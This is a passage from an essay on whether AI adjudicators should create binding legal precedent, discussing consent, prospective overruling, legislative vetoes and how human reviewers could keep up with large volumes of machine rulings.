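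On the opposing view, reliability and cost are reason enough to use an AI adjudicator. Nobody consents to a particular human judge either, and a defendant can't escape a lawsuit by refusing to recognise the court. A right to a human judge is worth little to a buyer who can't afford a hearing. Article 6 also guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time", which human judges could hardly provide if agents brought millions of claims. If an AI adjudicator made fewer mistakes than the judge it replaced, insisting on a human judge would leave more people with wrong decisions.

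This argument is strong for routine disputes but much weaker for precedent, which mostly concerns questions with no settled answer to check a machine against.

Consent doesn't solve the problem of precedent either, since the parties can't agree for everyone a ruling would later bind. Even the parties' own consent may be inadequate. If the buyer's agent accepts an AI adjudicator in a fraction of a second as one of 200 contract terms, the buyer probably hasn't given "fully informed" consent.

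Human precedent also binds people who never agreed to it. Its authority over them is legitimate because the law appointed the judge, the judge published her reasons, and an elected legislature can change the result. Machine-made precedent could perhaps meet the first two conditions through a statute that authorised the adjudicators and required them to publish their reasons. The third condition requires a legislature that can find and change the rulings it disagrees with.

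### Giving people time to intervene

Legislatures usually override a court by passing a new law. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the US Supreme Court set a strict deadline for complaints about unequal pay, and Congress overrode the ruling 20 months later. In that time, AI agents could exploit a bad ruling many millions of times.

Prospective overruling, which the Montana Supreme Court used in the dispute over railway freight charges, applies a new rule only to later conduct. If the court also postpones the starting date, people have a chance to act before the rule takes effect. In *Spanel v. Mounds View School District* (1962), a five-year-old boy was hurt on a defective slide in his kindergarten. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided that school districts should lose their immunity from such claims, but only for injuries after the next session of the state legislature ended, so the boy's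 claim failed. The legislature used that session to pass its own statute on school districts' immunity.

An AI panel could do the same with the survey ruling. It could announce in August that from December it will treat stock advice to commission a survey as misleading, unless the legislature decides otherwise. Sellers who relied on the old ruling would keep their deals, but agents could go on giving the stock advice until December.

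Like the railway in Montana, the boy's side persuaded the court and got nothing, which discourages such challenges. A court can make an exception and apply the new rule to the parties in front of it, but the US Supreme Court rejected that approach for federal civil law in *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993) because it treats people with the same claim differently. Paying successful challengers from public funds would avoid that unfairness without making sellers liable for conduct the old precedent allowed.

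### Does a veto mean anything if nobody reads the rulings?

A legislative veto over individual rulings gives people more direct control, because each ruling stands only if legislators don't reject it. The US Congress once had this power over deportation cases. In 1975 a House committee reviewed 340 cases in which officials had allowed someone to stay in the country, and chose six to reverse, including that of Jagdish Chadha, a former student. The House approved the list without a debate or a recorded vote, and members didn't have a printed copy of the resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the veto because Congress could change people's legal rights only by passing a bill and presenting it to the President.

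Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which replaced the earlier legislative veto over agency regulations, Congress can cancel a regulation only with the President's signature or enough votes to override him. Congress cancelled only one of tens of thousands of regulations in the Act's first twenty years, then cancelled 16 in 2017 and 2018, after control of the government changed hands. The threat of cancellation may still have influenced officials who wanted to avoid it. But the record suggests that legislators use such a power when it suits their politics and otherwise leave most decisions unexamined.

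The House had only 340 cases, while AI panels could produce that many rulings in minutes. Vos expects that a judge who receives 1,000 machine decisions will end up approving them under pressure of time and money. Blycha and colleagues likewise warn that reviewers who face many requests grow tired and approve by reflex.

What happens to unread rulings therefore matters. Suppose 1,000 rulings a month are candidates for precedent and 50 of them are bad. A committee can read 100, and it recognises every bad ruling it reads.

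| Arrangement | Bad rulings that bind | Good rulings that bind |
|---|---|---|
| Veto, committee reads a random 100 | 45 | 950 |
| Veto, objections lead the committee to 40 of the bad ones | 10 | 950 |
| Rulings lapse unless the committee confirms them, random 100 | 0 | 95 |

Under a random veto, the committee hardly makes a difference. Requiring confirmation keeps out every bad ruling in this example, but also nine-tenths of the good ones. Objections help a great deal because they show the committee which rulings to review. In the hypothetical order, each agent could read all the rulings and report those that harmed its principal. But the firm that sells flats would object to every ruling that helped buyers, so the committee would need to limit how many objections each principal could file. The committee would also miss harms that nobody had discovered, such as damp behind fresh paint.

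The committee could also read a restatement instead of the rulings. Every few months, AI systems would condense the rulings on misleading answers into a page or two, which is short enough for people to read. The summary would become binding only after legislators or a citizens' panel had approved it. The approvers would need rival drafts, ideally from different models, with the disputed points marked and examples of who would win and lose. Otherwise the system that wrote the summary would largely determine what they approved.

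Blycha and colleagues suggest a remedy for tired reviewers that could also work for precedent. In their design, an agent that escalates too many questions loses some of its freedom to act until the number falls. A legal system could similarly make only as many rulings binding as its reviewers can read carefully. Case law would then develop roughly as fast as people can read it, so a legislature would have to give up much of the speed that made AI adjudicators attractive as a source of precedent.
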